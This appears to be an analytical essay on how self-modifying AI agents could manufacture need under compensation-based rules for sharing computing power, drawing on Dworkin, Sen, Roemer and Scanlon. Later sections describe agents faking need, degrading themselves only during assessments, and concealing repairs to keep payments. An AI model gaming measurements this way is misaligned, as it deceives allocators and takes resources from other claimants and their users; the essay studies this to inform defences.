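# How self-modifying agents could manufacture need under rules that compensate for it

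## Compensating for need when the claimant can change itself

Some rules for dividing a resource give a larger share to a claimant who has a handicap, an unmet need or a poor ability to turn the resource into well-being. Economists and philosophers devised these rules for people, and they usually treat the handicap as fixed. An artificial agent that can edit itself does not fit that assumption, because it may be able to create the need that the rule compensates for.

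Suppose ten artificial agents share 1,000 units of computing power, 100 units each. Agent 1 works for a blind user and has to turn every image it encounters into a spoken description, so it needs 50 more units than each of the others to function equally well. With only 100 units, it functions less well than they do, through no fault of its own or its user's. Most people would feel some inclination to give it more, and philosophers such as Ronald Dworkin and Amartya Sen have tried in different ways to turn that inclination into principles of justice.

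An allocation rule that follows this pull is a compensation rule. It gives a claimant more because the claimant has a handicap, an unmet need or low conversion efficiency. Conversion efficiency is how much of the outcome that matters a claimant gets from one unit of the resource. Theories differ on which outcome matters, such as well-being, functioning or the achievement of goals. For the ten agents, it is how well each does its work.

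### Two rules for the same need

Agent 1's need for "50 units more" could be of two kinds. It may be a fixed overhead, where the agent must use 50 units to run a speech model but otherwise works as well as the others. Or each step of its work may take 50% more units, so that it needs 150 units to do what another agent does with 100. The two readings are equivalent only when the other agents have exactly 100 units, and a different rule is natural for each.

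For a fixed overhead, the natural choice is the cost-covering rule, which first pays the cost of each claimant's need and then splits the rest equally. Let R be the total resource, n the number of agents, kᵢ the cost of agent i's need and Σk the sum of all such costs. Agent i's share is then

xᵢ = kᵢ + (R − Σk) / n

In the ten-agent case, the allocator sets aside 50 units for agent 1 and divides the remaining 950 equally among all ten. Agent 1 gets 145 units and each of the others gets 95. After its overhead uses up 50 units, agent 1 also has 95 left to work with.

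This formula follows from a simple model in the economics of fair compensation. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006), in *Compensation and responsibility*, survey a version in which a claimant's outcome is u = x + v(y), where x is a transfer and v(y) is an amount that depends on the claimant's trait y. Economists have interpreted v as a person's income before tax, or as the budget balance of a local office that a central body tops up. If v is a cost, −k, and everyone must end with the same outcome, then xᵢ − kᵢ must be equal for all. Since the shares must add up to R, the cost-covering formula is the only solution. The formula fails when meeting every need would take more than R, because the agents without needs would then have to hand over computing power they do not have. The usual solution is the maximin criterion, under which the allocator makes the worst-off claimant as well off as possible,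 even if those who remain better off receive nothing.

Where the need is proportional, the equal-outcome rule fits better. It gives each claimant whatever brings all of them to the same outcome. Write cᵢ for agent i's conversion efficiency, so that xᵢ units yield an outcome of cᵢxᵢ. Equal outcomes then require shares in proportion to 1/cᵢ:

xᵢ = R × (1/cᵢ) / Σ(1/c)

The nine ordinary agents have a conversion efficiency, c, of 1. Agent 1 needs 150 units where they need 100, so its c is 2/3. It gets about 143 units, each of the others gets about 95, and all ten reach an outcome of about 95. *A common ground for resource and welfare egalitarianism* (Moreno-Ternero and Roemer, 2010) uses a more general model of this kind, in which agents differ both in their ability to turn a resource into a comparable outcome and in their starting level.

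The rules give agent 1 almost the same amount, 145 units against 143, but only by coincidence. The amounts are no longer close when the pool grows to 2,000 units.

| Rule | Agent 1, pool of 1,000 | Each other agent | Agent 1, pool of 2,000 | Each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Cost-covering | 145 | 95 | 245 | 195 |
| Equal-outcome | 142.9 | 95.2 | 285.7 | 190.5 |

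Agent 1 stays 50 units ahead of the others under the cost-covering rule, however large the pool is, but under the equal-outcome rule its lead doubles when the pool doubles. Low conversion efficiency therefore entitles an agent to a fraction of everything the group ever shares, so having it, or appearing to have it, is more valuable than having or appearing to have a fixed cost of the same initial size.

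An allocator who finds full equality of outcomes too generous can compensate for need only partially. *Impartiality, Priority, and Solidarity in the Theory of Justice* (Moreno-Ternero and Roemer, 2006) treats outcome equality as the "extremely compensatory" extreme and resource equality as the "needs-blind" one, with a class of rules between them that equalise some index of outcome and resources together. An index that weighted the two equally would give agent 1 about 118 units. Partial compensation reduces the reward for low conversion efficiency but does not remove it, because any index that puts some weight on outcomes must give more to an agent that gets less out of each unit.

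### The utility monster in reverse

Philosophers have already discussed a claimant that undermines a rule of distribution by converting resources into well-being unusually well, rather than unusually badly. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more utility from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Utilitarianism ranks policies by total utility, so it seems to require everyone else to give up what they have to the monster, and Nozick counted this against the theory. Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that nobody can really imagine such a being, since its life would have to be millions of times better than any life we know. Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, argues that this requirement is too strong, because the monster's share depends on how much it gains from one more unit, not on its total well-being.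 In his example, two people divide a cake, and one person's well-being rises more steeply with the amount they get. The utilitarian division stays the same even if that person's well-being is lowered by a constant amount until they are the worse off of the two. Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, suggests that the intuition Nozick relied on may even reverse if the monster starts out in massive suffering.

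Compensation turns the monster round. To see this in the ten-agent case, suppose that extra computing power helps an agent less the more it already has, and let each agent's outcome be the square root of cᵢxᵢ. An allocator who wants the largest sum of outcomes will then hand out shares in proportion to c. An allocator who wants equal outcomes will hand them out in proportion to 1/c. Agent 1, with its efficiency of 2/3, gets about 69 units from the utilitarian allocator and about 143 from the egalitarian one. (If returns did not diminish at all, the utilitarian would give it nothing.)

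The low figure is why many people want a compensation rule. According to Fleurbaey and Maniquet, the economic literature on compensation grew partly out of work by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen in the early 1970s, which drew attention to a paradox in utilitarianism. A handicapped person is likely to gain less from an extra unit of income, so utilitarianism tends to give that person less than someone who is already better off. As a remedy, Sen proposed the "Weak Equity Axiom", which requires that if one person has lower utility than another at every level of income, the best allocation must not give the first person less income.

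But a rule that resolves the paradox can create its own monster by giving most of the resources to one agent. Suppose agent 1's efficiency were 1/100 instead of 2/3. Under the equal-outcome rule, it would receive about 917 of the 1,000 units, the other nine would get about 9 units each, and everyone would reach an outcome of about 9. The largest share goes to the worst converter, and the nine efficient agents each lose about nine tenths of what an equal split would have given them. Under the cost-covering rule, the largest share goes to the agent whose need takes the most resources to meet.

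Parfit's objection has little force against this reversed monster. He found it hard to picture Nozick's monster, whose life would have to be a million times better than the best human life. The reversed monster only has to be so inefficient that it gets almost nothing out of a resource, which is easy to picture because badly written programs already do this.

### What self-modification adds

Inefficiency on that scale would be a rare misfortune if claimants could not influence it. The economic models assume something close to this. Fleurbaey and Maniquet discuss compensation between individuals for traits such as social background, genetic endowment and health, which nobody can simply transfer to another person. The models take these traits as given and cover only the distribution of money. The survey reports a common view that people should bear the consequences of what they have fully chosen,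 but treats this view separately from moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care to avoid a loss when someone else will cover it.

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own code, weights, goals, memory or running conditions. (The weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine how it responds.) Some changes improve the agent, while others make it a worse converter. For example, it might delete stored results that saved it from repeating work, run each calculation at needlessly high precision, or adopt a goal that only a great deal of computing power can satisfy. A manufactured need is a need, real or apparent, that a claimant brings about because a rule compensates for it. Whether the agent benefits depends on the rule and on what it loses through the change.

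People can do something similar by neglecting their health, cultivating expensive tastes or exaggerating an injury. But human needs are mostly unchosen, slow to change and hard to reverse, and hardly anyone would give up their sight for a larger allowance. An agent may be able to choose its needs, change them quickly and then undo the change. If it keeps a copy of its earlier version, it can degrade itself on the day of an assessment and restore itself the next day, avoiding the lasting harm that deters people from injuring themselves. Building a mind to order may also be cheaper than altering a human one. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes this argument about the balance of pleasure and pain.

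Self-modification also disrupts how compensation rules sort traits. *Redistribution and compensation* (Fleurbaey and Bossert, 1996) characterises mechanisms that cancel the effect of some characteristics on people's incomes and preserve the effect of others. Deciding which characteristics to compensate for is an ethical or political choice made outside such models. For people, the kind of trait can often guide that choice, so a rule might compensate for blindness but not for a taste for rare food. The kind of trait is a poor guide for an agent that edits itself. Two agents may run equally slow code, one because its developers wrote it that way and the other because it rewrote itself. An allocator who looks only at the code will compensate both or neither.

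The problem lies partly in the future. Today's AI systems mostly run on weights and settings that their developers and operators chose, and institutions that would compensate an artificial agent for a handicap hardly exist. But weaker forms of the problem are already common. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions, notes or tools can change how much computing power a task takes, and the software that manages shared machines often allots memory and processor time according to what each job requests. The full problem would also require an agent with more control over its own workings and an allocator who treats its needs as a reason to give it more.

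The problem does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. The claimant may act for a human user, as agent 1 does, and the outcome that the rule tries to equalise can then be the user's. If such an agent inflates its needs, the people whom the other nine agents serve lose out, whether or not any of the ten agents feels anything. Even claims on an agent's own behalf do not require a theory of machine consciousness if the outcome that matters is the satisfaction of preferences, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, preferences in a functional sense are part of a convenient explanation of goal-directed behaviour. A sceptic may well deny that such preferences create any claim of justice, but that objection concerns who deserves compensation and does not remove the incentive to inflate needs where a rule already compensates for them.

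The three proposed defences against manufactured need are verification, a responsibility cut-off and a cap. Under verification, the allocator checks whether a need is real and where it came from before compensating it. A responsibility cut-off separates the disadvantages that society compensates from those that the claimant must bear, so an agent that deliberately made itself inefficient would have to bear the result. A cap limits compensation even when the need is real, which protects other claimants but leaves some genuine needs unmet.

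## Why a rule about resources ends up measuring need

An allocator could try to avoid manufactured need by ignoring needs and giving every claimant the same resources, regardless of what each gets out of them. Egalitarian philosophers have found this position hard to hold, and even theories meant to count only resources tend to end up including compensation.

### Equal goods for unequal people

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compared people's advantages by their "primary goods", the things every rational person would want, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. His difference principle gives priority to the people who have the fewest of them. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objected that this does nothing for a disabled person who has the same income and liberties as everyone else. That person may get much less out of the same income than others do, but an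 allocator who looks only at goods sees no shortfall.

Rawls had defended the omission by warning that "hard cases" can distract our moral perception by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity. Sen replied that hard cases do exist, and that the problem goes well beyond them because needs also vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size, which affects how much food and clothing people require. He saw an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's approach because it values goods themselves rather than what they do for people.

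Sen also rejected satisfaction as the measure. Some people would need champagne and caviar to become as content as others are with a sandwich and a beer, and an allocator who equalised utility would have to pay for the champagne. The same allocator might give nothing extra to a disabled person who was cheerful or had low expectations. Sen proposed equalising "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, to feed and clothe oneself and to take part in the life of the community. People differ substantially in how well they convert goods into capabilities, so some need more goods than others to reach the same capabilities. He admitted that weighing one capability against another is a serious difficulty, and that the weights would depend on the culture.

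Sen's proposal is therefore a compensation rule, with capability as the outcome that matters. Two years later, Ronald Dworkin instead tried to answer Sen's objection while still counting only resources.

### Equal shares at auction

Dworkin's 1981 article *What Is Equality?* has two parts, one against equality of welfare and one in favour of equality of resources. The second part starts with shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who want to divide everything on it equally. Giving each of them the same amount of every item would be equal but wasteful, because they want different things. Dworkin proposes an auction instead, which runs as follows:

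1. Every survivor receives the same number of clamshells, which have no use except as money.
2. An auctioneer lists the items for sale and proposes a price for each.
3. The survivors say what they would buy at those prices, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices until there is exactly one buyer for each item.
4. Everyone checks whether they would prefer anyone else's bundle of goods to their own. If nobody would, the division passes what Dworkin calls the envy test and counts as equal.

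Suppose ten survivors have 100 clamshells each, and the island consists of a beach and a hill of the same size, which can both be split into plots. Nine survivors want only beach and one wants only hill. The beach then sells for 900 clamshells and the hill for 100, so the hill-lover gets the whole hill while each of the others gets a ninth of the beach. Nobody wants to swap. The division passes the test because everyone had the same budget and faced the same prices, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it.

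The shares are equal in cost, though some are much larger than others. Pomona College lecture notes on the article compare a tiny flat in Manhattan with a large ranch in Wyoming, which can cost the same because so many other people want to live in Manhattan.

This explains why Dworkin refuses to compensate people for expensive tastes. If the hill-lover's preference shifts to the beach before the auction, she ends up with a tenth of the beach instead of a whole hill. She may well be less satisfied, but she had the same claim on the island as everyone else. Giving her a larger share would leave the others with less because her taste changed.

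Dworkin treats handicaps differently. He counts bodily and mental powers as resources, so a person born blind starts with fewer of them. That person can leave the auction with the same purchasing power as a sighted person and still envy what the sighted person has, because sight makes it possible to earn more and to do more with the same goods. Sight can't be transferred, so the compensation has to be money. Dworkin sets the amount by asking what insurance people would have bought if they hadn't known who would be handicapped.

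*Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a review in the *Philosophical Review*, describes the resulting standard as "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People's shares may differ because of what they choose to do, such as investing instead of consuming, but not because of what they were born with. G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson have disputed where Dworkin draws this line, but he needs one, because otherwise he would have to compensate either everyone who gets less satisfaction than others or nobody.

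### From equal resources to equal welfare

The economist John Roemer argued that this middle position is unstable. If bodily and mental powers count as resources, it is hard to see why a person's capacity for satisfaction should not. Roemer (1986) developed this argument into a theorem in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare*. He concluded that equalising resources and equalising welfare are indistinguishable under a "suitably general" conception of resources.

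The theorem concerns allocation mechanisms. An allocation mechanism is a function, F, that takes a description of a distribution problem and returns a division of the goods. The description states how many kinds of goods there are, how much of each is available, and what utility each claimant would get from any bundle. The goods are unnamed, so the division cannot depend on whether they are food or computing power. Roemer listed axioms that he thought anyone who wants to equalise resources should accept, and then worked out which mechanisms satisfy them all.

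Roemer (1988), in *Distributing Health*, explains the axioms of a later version, in which a United Nations agency divides resources among countries to raise the survival rate of infants. Applied to individual claimants, they are:

- Pareto optimality: no other available division would improve one claimant's outcome without making another's worse.
- Monotonicity: if the pool grows and nothing else changes, nobody's outcome falls.
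- Symmetry: if all claimants are identical, they get equal shares.
- Irrelevance of ancillary information: the division depends only on the available resources and on how well each claimant converts them, not on why.
- Consistency of resource allocation across dimensions (CONRAD): suppose the allocator has handed out some of the goods as planned and then applies the mechanism afresh to the rest. The remaining goods must go where the original plan would have sent them.
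- Deletion of irrelevant claimants: if a claimant who would get nothing withdraws, the other shares stay the same.
- Domain: the mechanism gives an answer for every possible problem, with any number of goods and any utility functions of a standard mathematical shape.

On a large domain of problems, only one mechanism satisfies all the axioms. In the 1986 version, that mechanism equalises the claimants' utilities. In the 1988 version, it is leximin, which makes the worst-off claimant as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Leximin produces equal outcomes whenever these are possible without waste. Population-weighted utilitarianism satisfies every axiom except monotonicity, because when the pool of resources grows, it can take resources from a claimant who converts them into utility poorly and give them to one who converts them well.

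Roemer motivated the consistency axiom with a story about two people, Andrea and Bob, who eat corn. Bob ends up with less utility because he has less of a hidden resource, endorphins (chemicals in the body that affect how good a person feels). Someone who cares only about resources might be indifferent to Bob's lower utility as such, but should take notice once they learn that he lacks a resource.

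The same reasoning works for software. Suppose agents A and B are built alike, but B has a smaller store of saved results, and each store is useful only to its owner. An allocator who counts the stores as resources will give B more computing power to make up for its smaller store. If the description omits the stores, B simply appears to get less out of each unit of computing power, but consistency requires the mechanism to divide the computing power as before. Since goods have no names, the mechanism must also treat every other agent that uses computing power equally poorly like B, whether or not a missing resource is the reason.

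A simple case shows how the other axioms then determine the amount. Let A and B share 200 units of computing power, with conversion efficiencies of 1 and 2/3. Suppose first that each outcome is capped at 80, and that both can reach 80 at once. The two are in the same position under a mechanism that depends only on attainable outcomes, so symmetry and Pareto optimality put both at 80. Now remove the cap. This only adds possibilities, so under monotonicity, neither outcome can fall. Keeping both at 80 takes 80 units for A and 120 for B, which is the whole pool, so the mechanism must divide it that way, as the equal-outcome rule would.

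Such a mechanism ignores why a claimant uses resources inefficiently, as one of Roemer's own examples shows. One country has clean water, a good climate and a corrupt government that siphons off part of any aid. Another has dirty water, a bad climate and a conscientious civil service. If both turn aid into infant survival equally badly, the mechanism must give them the same amount per head. Roemer concedes that this may be contentious. For claimants who can make themselves inefficient, it is also the mechanism's most important feature, because it means that waste is compensated just as misfortune is.

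### Naming the goods

Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, replied that some of Roemer's axioms would be accepted only by a welfarist, someone who already thinks utility is all that matters. Pareto optimality and monotonicity both measure gains and losses in utility. Someone who wants to equalise resources could accept versions that measure the size of people's bundles instead, for example by requiring that nobody's bundle shrinks when the pool grows. But comparing the size of two bundles requires knowing which goods they contain, and Roemer's domain axiom removes that information.

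Scanlon objects that the consistency axiom covers far more than hidden resources. People may enjoy a certain cracker only with a certain cheese, so that their utility from crackers depends on how much cheese they have. Cheese is not then a hidden ingredient of their personality, as endorphins might be, but the axiom applies in both cases because it depends only on how utility varies with quantities. In Scanlon's view, the most natural reason to accept such a broad axiom is that utility sums up everything relevant to justice, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish.

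A footnote in Roemer's later paper offers some support for this objection. He points out that a market in which everyone starts with an equal share of the goods breaks the consistency axiom, though he finds it hard to call such a market irrational. Dworkin's auction is essentially such a market, so anyone who finds the auction fair has a reason to doubt the axiom.

The domain axiom also faces a practical objection. Roemer examined how the World Health Organization divided its budgets among regions from 1978 to 1989, and found only one clear breach of monotonicity. He thought it reasonable to suppose that the planners were also following the other axioms, except the domain axiom. Yet they did not follow leximin, which would have sent all new money to the region with the worst health until it caught up with the next. Roemer's explanation is that the planners face only about twelve budgets in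 a generation, and the axioms require equal outcomes only from a mechanism that must handle every conceivable problem. A real allocator can therefore satisfy the other axioms for a very long time without equalising outcomes.

Scanlon proposes that a theory of justice should focus on which goods it distributes. People with different preferences still share general interests in food, shelter, education and the opportunity to follow their religion. A society can draw up a list of resources that serve these interests and divide them fairly. Believers hold to their religion because they think it right and do not regard it as bad luck, so the society owes no compensation if one person's religion turns out to be more burdensome than another's. Someone who wants to add an item to the list has to name the interest it serves, and a strong preference for the item is a weak argument for adding it.

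Roemer and Scanlon disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Scanlon reports that Roemer concluded that an adequate theory must pay attention to the names of goods, not that everyone should aim at equal welfare. The theorem shows that if a theory of equal resources ignores those names and counts anything that affects utility as a resource, it has to equalise utility. To avoid this, the theory must treat some causes of low utility as missing resources and others as the claimant's own responsibility, which is Dworkin's distinction between handicaps and tastes. The compromise rules of Moreno-Ternero and Roemer still face this difficulty because they measure welfare in part.

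Roemer also left incentives out of the theorem. In a passage that Scanlon quotes, he describes his work as "first-best normative analysis", meaning analysis of which allocation would be desirable if everyone knew everything. He adds that incentive problems would have to be considered when designing institutions. His argument that a theory of resources leads towards compensation therefore doesn't account for how claimants would respond to that compensation.

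### The same cost as a goal or as a limit

Self-modification makes it harder to distinguish a handicap from a taste. This is an inference from the arguments above, since Dworkin, Roemer and Scanlon don't discuss claimants that can rewrite themselves. For people, the distinction rests partly on the body, since nobody can turn a love of champagne into blindness. But an agent may be able to implement the same costly disposition either as a goal or as a limit on what it can do.

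Take agent 2, one of the nine ordinary agents that share 1,000 units of computing power with agent 1. Suppose it comes to process every picture at full resolution, so that it now needs 150 units to do what it used to do with 100. It could bring this about in at least three ways:

- It adds a goal to its instructions, such as "always work from the full picture".
- It deletes the routine that shrinks pictures, so that it can no longer work in any other way.
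- It moves to a machine whose image processor accepts only full-size pictures.

The agent may behave identically and use the same amount of computing power in all three cases. Yet the goal looks like an expensive taste, while the missing routine and the restrictive processor look like handicaps. Under an equal-outcome rule that compensates only for handicaps, agent 2 gets about 95 units if the allocator classifies its demand as a taste and about 136 if it classifies it as a handicap. An agent that already wanted full resolution would therefore have good reason to build that preference in as a limit.

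The distinction between a preference and an incapacity is even less clear in neural networks. An agent may process pictures at full resolution because of a tendency that training has spread across millions of weights, with no written goal or missing part to explain it. Which term applies may then depend more on how the observer defines them than on anything in the agent.

Sen's approach solves part of this problem. An agent that rewrites itself to be dissatisfied gains nothing from an allocator who measures capabilities, because it can still do everything it could before. But an agent that deletes a useful routine does lose a capability, so its claim would count. Scanlon's list of named interests also helps, since it is hard to present a love of full resolution as an interest that all agents share. The list helps less if the agent removes something that serves an interest already on it, such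 as its ability to communicate.

Scanlon's case for leaving preferences to the individual also depends on his observation that people want their preferences to stand up to reflection and do not think they have a reason to change them just because a change would bring more utility. An agent that edits its goals in response to an allocation rule would not have this attitude. An allocator could still refuse to compensate such an agent, but it would need to know how the agent came to have goals that take more resources to satisfy.

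### Equal budgets for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a Dworkin-style auction for AI agents that trade on behalf of human users. They worry that users with better agents will get better deals, and cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate more successfully. They propose giving every user the same initial amount of a virtual currency, which the agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, proprietary datasets, specialised tools and priority in the task queue. The aim is an outcome that passes the envy test, meaning that no user would prefer another user's bundle and leftover currency to their own.

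Tomašev and colleagues describe such outcomes as "ambition sensitive" and "endowment-insensitive", because every user's agent has the same amount to spend. The proposal doesn't compensate users whose agents are less capable, though this description makes it sound as if it does. The researchers acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or use what they buy more efficiently, which could make the outcome unfair.

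The example of the ten agents shows how much this leaves out. If computing power is the only thing for sale and each user has the same budget, each agent buys 100 units, as under an equal split. Agent 1 converts them at an efficiency of 2/3, so its user gets an outcome of about 67 while the other users get 100. The division still passes the envy test, because all ten bundles are the same and the auction does not include the agents themselves. Agent 1's user might still want to swap agents with any other user, just as Dworkin's blind survivor would envy a sighted one. The proposal adopts Dworkin's auction but omits the compensation for handicaps that he added to it.

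In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) give further reasons to expect such gaps. They argue that people with formally equal access to AI agents can still benefit very differently, because they differ in the skills and knowledge that turn an agent's output into something valuable. Differences between the agents could also directly worsen outcomes for the weaker side in a negotiation.

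Equal budgets have an advantage that *Virtual Agent Economies* does not claim for them. Because every user gets the same budget, an agent cannot increase its user's share by becoming less efficient, so the auction does not reward manufactured need. The auction avoids rewarding it by leaving Sen's objection unanswered. If the designers added a payment for users with weaker agents, they would have to measure how weak each agent is, and an agent could then raise its user's budget by performing badly when measured.

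## Lowered efficiency, costly requirements and false claims

An agent may perform badly when an allocator measures it because it is pretending, has really become worse, has a fault, or has a good reason to work in a way that uses more resources. Asking whether the agent caused its own need does not distinguish these cases.

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, describes people who need twice the usual resources to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Some have failing kidneys and need dialysis. Others buy their food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because they can't be bothered to walk to a street market. Cohen thinks it unfair to make everyone else pay for such easily avoidable waste. Manufactured need is a narrower category than avoidable need, though, because it involves exploiting a rule, and the Fortnum's customer would shop there even if nobody compensated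 him.

### Three conditions

Egalitarian philosophers have no standard definition of manufactured need. The one proposed here combines ideas from their debates about chosen tastes with others from work on moral hazard and on cheating in sport. A claimant manufactures a need when all of these conditions hold:

1. Authorship: the need, or the appearance of it, results from the claimant's own act.
2. Motive: the claimant acted because the rule pays for need.
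3. Dependence: the claimant would not have done it otherwise.

The authorship condition is not met if agent 2's owner installs a slow image processor to get the agent a larger share. The need exists only because the rule compensates for it, but the owner manufactured it and agent 2 had no say. Owners also impose requirements for reasons unrelated to the rule. To protect patients, a hospital might make its agent keep their records in an encrypted store, which slows the agent down. An innocent fault, such as a failing memory chip, meets none of the conditions, because nobody did anything to bring the need about.

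The motive condition separates manufactured need from ordinary moral hazard. Suppose agent 3 stops clearing out its store of saved results, which grows until every search is slow. If the agent is merely careless, and would have been just as careless under an equal split, it resembles the Fortnum's customer. If it stopped because it knew the allocator would cover the slowdown, authorship and dependence both hold, provided that failing to act counts as an act. This is still ordinary moral hazard, because the agent wants to save itself the upkeep and would prefer not to slow down. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) makes a similar point about car insurance, where drivers and their insurers would both rather avoid an accident. An agent that manufactures need wants the slowdown itself, or the appearance of one, because the allocator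 will compensate for it.

The motive condition also requires more than foreseeing the compensation. An agent might rewrite its code so that engineers can read it, knowing that it will run more slowly and therefore receive more computing power. The law often treats such a consequence as intended. According to Makitov, Vanlandewijck and McNamee, in *Intentional Misrepresentation of abilities in Paralympic sport*, a widespread view in common law is that people intend whatever they know is virtually certain to follow from their conduct. The motive condition is stricter, because otherwise every agent that understood the rule would be manufacturing need whenever it accepted a disadvantage for some other purpose.

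Without the dependence condition, the definition would also cover some worthwhile upgrades. Suppose agent 4 switches to a speech model that takes 20 more units and gives its users much clearer descriptions. The payment may have been reason enough to switch, but if the clearer descriptions were also reason enough, the agent would have switched anyway and the rule has not created any need. A rise in need can also be unobjectionable for another reason. Cohen discusses Dworkin's example of Jude, who has very modest desires until he reads Hemingway and cultivates a wish to watch bullfights. Jude now needs more money, though still less than other people, and Cohen sees no manifest injustice in giving him enough to travel to Spain. An allocator who looked only at the increase would be more suspicious of Jude than of someone who had always been expensive to satisfy.

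### The forms of manufactured need

Para sport has faced similar behaviour in people. Officials sort athletes into classes by how far their impairments limit them, so an athlete who appears more impaired may face weaker opponents. The International Paralympic Committee prohibits misleading the officials about this. Its *International Standard for Intentional Misrepresentation* (2025) lists examples including submitting forged medical documents, deliberately underperforming in the evaluation, sending another person in the athlete's place, and tiring oneself out beforehand. The standard treats all of these as the same offence, even though an exhausted athlete really is weaker during the test, while a forged document describes an impairment the athlete does not have.

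Kleinberg and Raghavan's model helps to separate real changes from faked ones. In the model, an evaluator cannot observe the attribute that matters, only features that depend on it. A student can raise a test score by studying, which also improves what the student knows, or by cheating, which improves only the score. The model's agents want to score well, while a claimant under a compensation rule may want to score badly, but the claimant has the same two options. It can lower its conversion efficiency, or it can alter only the signs from which the allocator estimates that efficiency. The real change is better for a teacher but may be worse for an allocator, because an agent that has really become less efficient wastes resources, while one that is pretending can still use them well.

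In real degradation, the agent does lower its conversion efficiency, as agent 2 would by deleting the routine that shrinks pictures. While the damage lasts, the extra computing power goes into doing the same work less efficiently. The agent or its user shares in the loss unless the compensation more than makes up for it.

A costly requirement is a preference or operating condition that is expensive to satisfy. In another example Cohen takes from Dworkin, a man called Louis trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Cohen would not give Louis a special allowance, though Knight (2009) reports that Cohen later modified his account of which tastes deserve compensation. Even in 1989, Cohen did not criticise people for developing such tastes, because they may have all kinds of reasons. *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (Kaplow, 2007) adds that the choice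 is irrational on its face, and that people's reasons for making it could affect how a moral theory should treat them. A compensation rule can supply a reason where none existed. An agent that starts to insist on full-resolution pictures to get the payment has manufactured a need, even if it then sincerely wants them.

An agent that has adopted a resource-intensive requirement, unlike one that has really degraded, could still work with few resources if it gave up the requirement. This test is only rough, because a goal that the agent cannot drop works much like a limit on its abilities.

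A false need is one that the agent claims or displays but does not have. It may involve no false statement. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) describes a search company that provided dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough. Some users added useless loops to their programs to keep the processors busy. The usage measurements were accurate, but the work did not require that much computing power.

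However, users often overstate their needs innocently. *UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling* describes users of shared computing clusters who must request enough resources to cover their jobs' peak demand. Many create these jobs with convenience software and do not know how much the jobs will use, so they rely on default settings or cautious estimates. Their requests may be as inflated as those of the users with the loops. But they meet the authorship condition without meeting the motive condition, because they are guarding against a failed job and gain nothing from the excess itself.

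Temporary degradation is real degradation that the agent undoes after the assessment. The table compares it with degradation that the agent leaves in place.

| Form | At the assessment | Afterwards | Where the extra resources go | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting real degradation | The agent truly converts resources less well | It still does | Into the inefficiency | Other claimants, and often the agent or its user |
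| Costly requirement | The agent truly has the requirement | It keeps the requirement until it gives it up | Into meeting the requirement | Other claimants |
| False need | The agent has no such need | It still has none | To other uses | Other claimants |
| Temporary degradation | The agent truly converts resources less well | It is as efficient as before | To other uses | Other claimants |

The "other claimants" include those with genuine needs, such as agent 1 and its blind user.

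### A true claim with the payoff of a lie

An agent that lowers its efficiency temporarily can gain as much as one that fakes the loss, without lying about its condition. Suppose agent 1's need is genuine and the allocator applies the equal-outcome rule, so that agent 2 can again raise its share from about 95 units to about 136 by lowering its efficiency to 2/3. If agent 2 leaves its efficiency there, everyone's outcome, including its own, falls from about 95 to about 91. If it only pretends to lower its efficiency, its outcome rises to about 136, while the other nine agents still end up at about 91. If it lowers its efficiency for the assessment and then restores it, its outcome is also about 136, and even a perfect test of its efficiency on the day of the assessment would confirm its claim.

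People can lower their own efficiency only crudely. Makitov and colleagues mention stories of athletes who exhaust themselves before an evaluation to impair their strength and coordination. An athlete cannot choose exactly how weak to be, and has to recover before competing. An agent that controls its own settings could set its efficiency to exactly 2/3 and return to normal within seconds. If the assessment took one hour in a 30-day month, the agent would lose about 0.05% of that month's potential work.

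The agent might not need to damage itself, since it could disconnect its store of saved results during the test. The IPC standard also covers a similar case, in which athletes intentionally attend an evaluation without the equipment they plan to use in competition, unless their sport's rules allow it. The effect on other claimants is the same whether the agent disconnects the store or deletes it and restores it from a backup.

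It is harder to classify an agent that loses efficiency through a fault it did not cause, receives compensation and later repairs itself. The original need was not manufactured. But if the agent conceals the repair to keep the payment, the need counts as manufactured from then on, even if the agent's claim stays the same. The IPC standard similarly forbids athletes from deliberately failing to report a change in an impairment that may call for a new medical review.

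### Hard cases

Agent 5 moves to a slower but more private architecture, and would have moved for half the subsidy. Suppose that it is the only agent with a special need, that the new architecture has a fixed overhead of 40 units, and that the allocator uses the cost-covering rule. If agent 5 doesn't move, it has 100 units for its work. If it moves, it has 96 units left after the overhead with full compensation, 78 if the allocator covers only half the overhead, and 60 with no compensation. The move is therefore worthwhile if the agent values the added privacy at more than 4 units with full compensation, 22 with half, and 40 with none.

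If the agent would have moved at half the subsidy, we can infer only that it values privacy at more than 22 units. If the value is 50, it would have moved without any compensation, so the dependence condition fails and the need is not manufactured. If the value is 30, it would not have moved without some compensation, so the authorship and dependence conditions both hold.

Whether the definition applies then depends on the agent's motive. The agent may have wanted privacy all along, and the payment only made it affordable, which would be close to moral hazard. Or it may have looked for any change that would qualify for payment and picked privacy because it liked that best. It could also have had both motives, in which case it is unclear whether the definition applies.

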